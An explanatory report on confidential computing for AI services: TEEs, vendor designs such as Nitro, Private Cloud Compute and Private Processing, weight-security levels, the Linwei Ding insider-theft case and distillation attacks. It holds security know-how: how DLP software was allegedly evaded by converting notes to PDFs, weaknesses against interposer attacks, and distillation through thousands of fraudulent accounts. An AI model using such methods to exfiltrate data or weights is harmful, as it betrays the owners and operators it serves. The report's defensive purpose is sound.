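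External tools are the largest of these leaks. If the model sends a list of a patient's medicines to an outside service to check for interactions, the service's operator can read the list. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in an Amazon enclave and verifies its exact image. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic can read them even though the hardware has worked as designed.

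Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that data owners be able to audit the flow of their data and check that the program doesn't save, copy or log it in a way that allows later access. The hospital can ask for a list of every place its data goes, which fields are sent there, how long they are kept and who can read them. The auditor can then compare the list with the source code for the measured program.

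### How four services restrict their own staff

Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all describe designs that prevent their own administrators from accessing customers' data. Amazon's design, the Nitro System, is the foundation of its general cloud servers, while the other three are for AI services the companies built for their own users.

Amazon's staff can't log in to a Nitro host. They manage it through a fixed set of commands. Amazon logs these commands, and none of them gives access to customers' memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's service terms also include this guarantee. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

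That promise covers Amazon's staff but not its customers' staff. If the software company rents a Nitro server, its engineers can log in to their virtual machine and read the hospital's records. To prevent that, the company can use a Nitro Enclave, an isolated machine with no login, no permanent storage and only a local channel to the server that started it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that administrators who can't log in may still have controls that duplicate a machine, shut it down or change its security policy, so a provider has to restrict those too.

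In November 2025, Google followed Apple's Private Cloud Compute with Private AI Compute, which runs on AMD processors and Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Meta's service for WhatsApp is called Private Processing.

| Service | Staff login | What may leave in logs | User's identity | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | None on the host | The customer decides for its own software | Amazon knows the account | NCC Group's review of the design |
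| Apple Private Cloud Compute | No remote shell or general debugging tools | Only fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance | Hidden by an outside relay and one-time tokens | Published software images, a test environment for researchers and rewards of up to $1 million |
| Google Private AI Compute | No shell on the TPU servers | Statistics combined across users | Hidden by outside relays and anonymous tokens | NCC Group's review of 2025 |
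| Meta Private Processing | No remote shell, even from the host | Limited data on reliability | Hidden by an outside relay and anonymous credentials | Trail of Bits' audit |

The relay separates who is asking from what they ask. It sees the user's network address but only ciphertext, while the service receives the request from the relay's address. The service still has to know that the user is entitled to an answer, and Apple solves this with blind signatures. The user's device creates a random token t, multiplies its hash by a disguise made from a random number r, and sends the result b to Apple:

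b = H(t) · rᵉ mod N

Here e and N are Apple's public key. Apple checks the user's account and signs b with its private key d:

bᵈ = H(t)ᵈ · r mod N

The device divides by r and gets H(t)ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the device later presents the token, Apple can verify the signature but can't link the token to the account. This makes it hard for an insider who wants one person's prompts to steer that person's requests to a server the insider has tampered with.

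Hiding the sender would help the hospital less, because the record contains the patient's name and the software company knows which customers it serves.

NCC Group, an outside reviewer, assessed the design of Nitro. Its review of Google's service went further and found a timing leak in the relay that could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. NCC Group also found three flaws in attestation that allowed denial of service and other protocol attacks. Google judged the timing leak low-risk because traffic from many users would obscure it. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data, unless the organisation as a whole decided to expose it.

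Trail of Bits audited Meta's service before launch, with the results described earlier. Meta published its security guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, in June 2025 and has revised it twice since, most recently in October 2026. An audit covers only one version, so customers need to know how much has changed since.

Apple's approach has an advantage here, since researchers can examine each public release without waiting for Apple to commission another report. In each of the three AI services, one company still writes the software and decides what to release. The services protect well against a single curious engineer but less well against that company's management.

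### Monitoring abuse without reading prompts

Providers read some conversations for defensible reasons, such as finding users who are writing malware or planning violence. Someone has to see the text to judge an ambiguous case or notice a new kind of abuse, which is much harder when the service hides prompts from its own staff. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on Meta's confidential chatbot, says the design makes both human review of flagged conversations and personalised advertising more difficult, and defends these trade-offs.

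Gloria Z argues that privacy and misuse prevention are compatible. In her proposal, the software inside the TEE sends every request through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. A filter could block requests for help with malware without showing the prompt to anyone. If the attested configuration includes the filter, the hospital can also check which rules apply to its records.

A filter of this kind processes only what passes through its own VM, so it can't easily detect someone who spreads a harmful task over many accounts. Its developers also get no real examples to improve it with. If the filter is public, attackers can practise against it. The provider could keep the filter secret and have an auditor check it, as with a secret system prompt, but ordinary users would then have to trust the auditor.

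Controlled disclosure is the alternative for serious cases. When the filter flags a conversation, the VM encrypts it to a special review key, and two organisations each hold half of that key. Neither can read the conversation alone. The difficulty is how many innocent conversations this would expose. If b is the share of conversations that are abusive, s the share of abusive ones that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, then the share of disclosures that are correct is

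s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If 100 out of a million conversations are abusive, a filter that catches 95% of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would disclose 95 abusive conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 9% of the disclosed conversations would be abusive.

A filter's mistakes often aren't random, so requiring several flags before disclosure may not screen them out. A general-purpose filter might flag the same ward every day because the hospital's records describe overdoses, injuries to children and suicide attempts. The hospital should insist that flagged records go to a reviewer it employs.

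Disclosure is also a permitted export, so anyone who can change the filter can use it for surveillance. A provider that adopts disclosure should record every change to the filter in a public log and publish the number of disclosures. Providers can instead rely on reports from users, who already have the text and can choose to send it. That can work when one person abuses another through a service, but nobody will report a conversation between only the abuser and the model.

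### The EFF's objection to TEEs in encrypted messaging

Meta's use of Private Processing in WhatsApp raises a question about encryption that the hospital's service doesn't. Under WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the keys to a conversation, but an AI feature that runs on a server has to read messages there.

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that TEEs do not remove this conflict. Secure messaging assumes that a conversation is private to its participants, and end-to-end encryption helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read the messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. When a feature needs more computing power, companies move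 the work to their servers and present TEEs as the solution.

The EFF says that messaging companies must not weaken existing security by letting AI features leak text automatically, and that users need an accessible way to turn AI access off. It also wants AI built into a device to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly concludes that TEEs can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. It argues that a user who pastes messages into a chatbot doesn't strictly violate the encryption's design, but that an app that makes this easy has to process the messages in a way that preserves the encryption, for example on the user's own device.

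Meta's approach relies partly on user choice. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's engineers promised to keep the AI features optional and to disclose when they use Private Processing. People can also use the Advanced Chat Privacy setting to keep messages in sensitive chats out of AI features. Meta's technical paper, as quoted in PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, sets the goal that nobody, including Meta and WhatsApp, should gain access to messages users share with the system.

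Meta can also point out that before Incognito Chat, conversations with a cloud chatbot reached the provider in readable form, as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains. Meta designed Incognito Chat, which it announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and its separate AI app, to prevent this.

The two sides are largely comparing TEEs with different things. A TEE is clearly more private than a chatbot whose operator can read everything, but less private than a message that never leaves the participants' phones, because its secrecy also depends on AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware, Meta's code and the absence of flaws like those in earlier sections. The EFF's objection is therefore strongest for summaries of group chats, where one member's decision to use AI sends the other members' messages to a server, whereas someone who chats alone with an AI model exposes mostly their own words.

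Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) considers future AI systems that turn large amounts of private data into compact, valuable summaries of people's lives, and asks whether these systems will work on their users' behalf at all. Attestation could show which software wrote such a summary, but not whose interests it serves.

### Copies of the weights outside the VM

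Unlike a customer's prompts, the weights originate in the software company's own training cluster, where they usually exist in readable form long before any confidential VM loads them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restrict their design to inference and warn that insecure backups can defeat it.

| Copy | Why it exists | How the company can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Engineers resume from them after a failure | Encrypt them, keep few and delete the rest on schedule |
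| Evaluation copies | Testers measure the model's abilities and safety | Let testers send prompts without access to the file |
| Research copies | Researchers examine or adjust the weights | Keep them on an isolated network with few users |
| Compressed versions | Smaller numbers let the model run on cheaper hardware | Treat them like the original |
| Backups | The company needs them after a disaster | Store the key separately from the backup |
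| Deployment copies | The service answers requests with them | Release the key only after attestation |

Compressing the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits a parameter shrinks it from 140 GB to 35 GB. The compressed version loses some quality, but a thief can copy it in a quarter of the time and run it on fewer GPUs.

Suppose the software company has 20 checkpoints, three evaluation copies, two backups and four deployments. Attested key release protects only the four deployments, so a sensible thief would target one of the other 25 copies.

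Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the copies of the weights that exist before deployment. The company can harden its training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them. Or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. The second option is much harder, because training takes many more GPUs than answering requests and researchers often need to look inside the model.

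### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company did not involve weights or prompts. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. Google gave him access to confidential information for that job, according to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 account of the indictment.

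Evidence at Ding's trial showed that he took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the pages contained detailed information about Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

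The indictment also alleged that Ding got past Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential files leaving the network, by copying text from source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023, he allegedly had a colleague scan Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

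On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four others.

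A TEE would almost certainly not have prevented this theft. Ding took documents he was allowed to open on his laptop, and a TEE protects data while a server processes it. Isolation might have limited what else an engineer in his position could take. For example, if Google had kept a model's weights readable only inside TEEs, his access to design documents wouldn't have given him the weights.

Ordinary controls on documents were more relevant. The indictment alleged uploads of more than 500 files over about 49 weeks, or roughly ten a week, which is hard to distinguish from normal work. Changing the format apparently got the files past a system that looked for particular content. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have worked for any format, but the system would have had to distinguish a personal Google Cloud account from the company's own. Google could also have let engineers read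 the most sensitive designs only on a remote screen that doesn't allow copying, though this would have made their work somewhat harder.

### What RAND recommends for the most valuable weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a company could withstand. SL4 and SL5 cover attackers from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends these two levels for models with dangerous capabilities, whose theft could do great harm.

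At both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the weights when it is available. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside it and stay there. The company must also specify the TEE's code in advance, audit it and sign it. The audit must confirm that the code uses the weights only as the AI workload requires and doesn't leak them.

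The physical requirement is a serious obstacle because Intel and AMD don't promise protection against cheap interposer attacks. A company can't credibly claim SL4 or SL5 just by switching on TDX or SEV-SNP. It would also need strong physical security around the servers, and even then it would be relying on that security for protection that RAND requires the TEE to provide.

RAND's report also proposes measures that don't depend on a TEE, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. For SL5, it suggests isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

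A bandwidth limit works because weights are much bigger than answers. If the hospital's service produces 1,000 summaries of 2 KB a day, a connection limited to 100 KB a second could easily carry the 2 MB total, but copying the 140 GB of weights through it would take 16 days instead of the 112 seconds in the first section. Anthropic adopted a similar limit in May 2025 when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The limit would hardly have slowed Ding, because his 2,000 pages would have passed through in under two minutes if they came to 10 MB.

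RAND has since published a broader guide to AI security. Its appendix *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines the technology and lists products, including AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It doesn't set out or revise the five levels, so the 2024 report remains the one to use for SL4 and SL5. The appendix repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The interposer attacks contradict that claim, so a company planning for SL4 shouldn't rely on it.

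### Copying a model through its answers

Even if every copy of the weights stayed secret, the software company would still be giving away information about its model with each summary. A competitor can collect many prompts and answers and train a model of its own to imitate them, a method known as distillation. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces

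L(θ) = −Σ log q_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q_θ is the probability that the new model, with weights θ, gives to each token of the original model's answer. The lower L gets, the more closely the new model reproduces those answers. This training doesn't recover the original weights, and the new model may behave quite differently on kinds of prompt that the competitor didn't collect. But that may not matter for a narrow job such as summarising patient records.

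Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against this sort of reverse-engineering among the model owner's requirements. A TEE can't provide these defences, because the competitor uses the service as any paying customer does. The VM passes attestation and the weights stay encrypted, but the competitor still receives the model's answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed the largest known case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and they don't show how much those companies' models improved as a result.

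The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a legitimate heavy user could reach in a few months, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by linking accounts through their network addresses, request details and patterns of use. Relays and anonymous tokens remove these clues. A service that hides its users' identities could still limit how many tokens it issues to each verified device or paying customer, but it would have much more difficulty detecting thousands of them working together.

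The software company is in a better position because it sells to hospitals it knows. It can forbid distillation in its contracts, cap each customer's requests and return the summary without the probabilities or reasoning behind it. A customer that sends 1,000 records a day would still collect 365,000 examples in a year through normal use.
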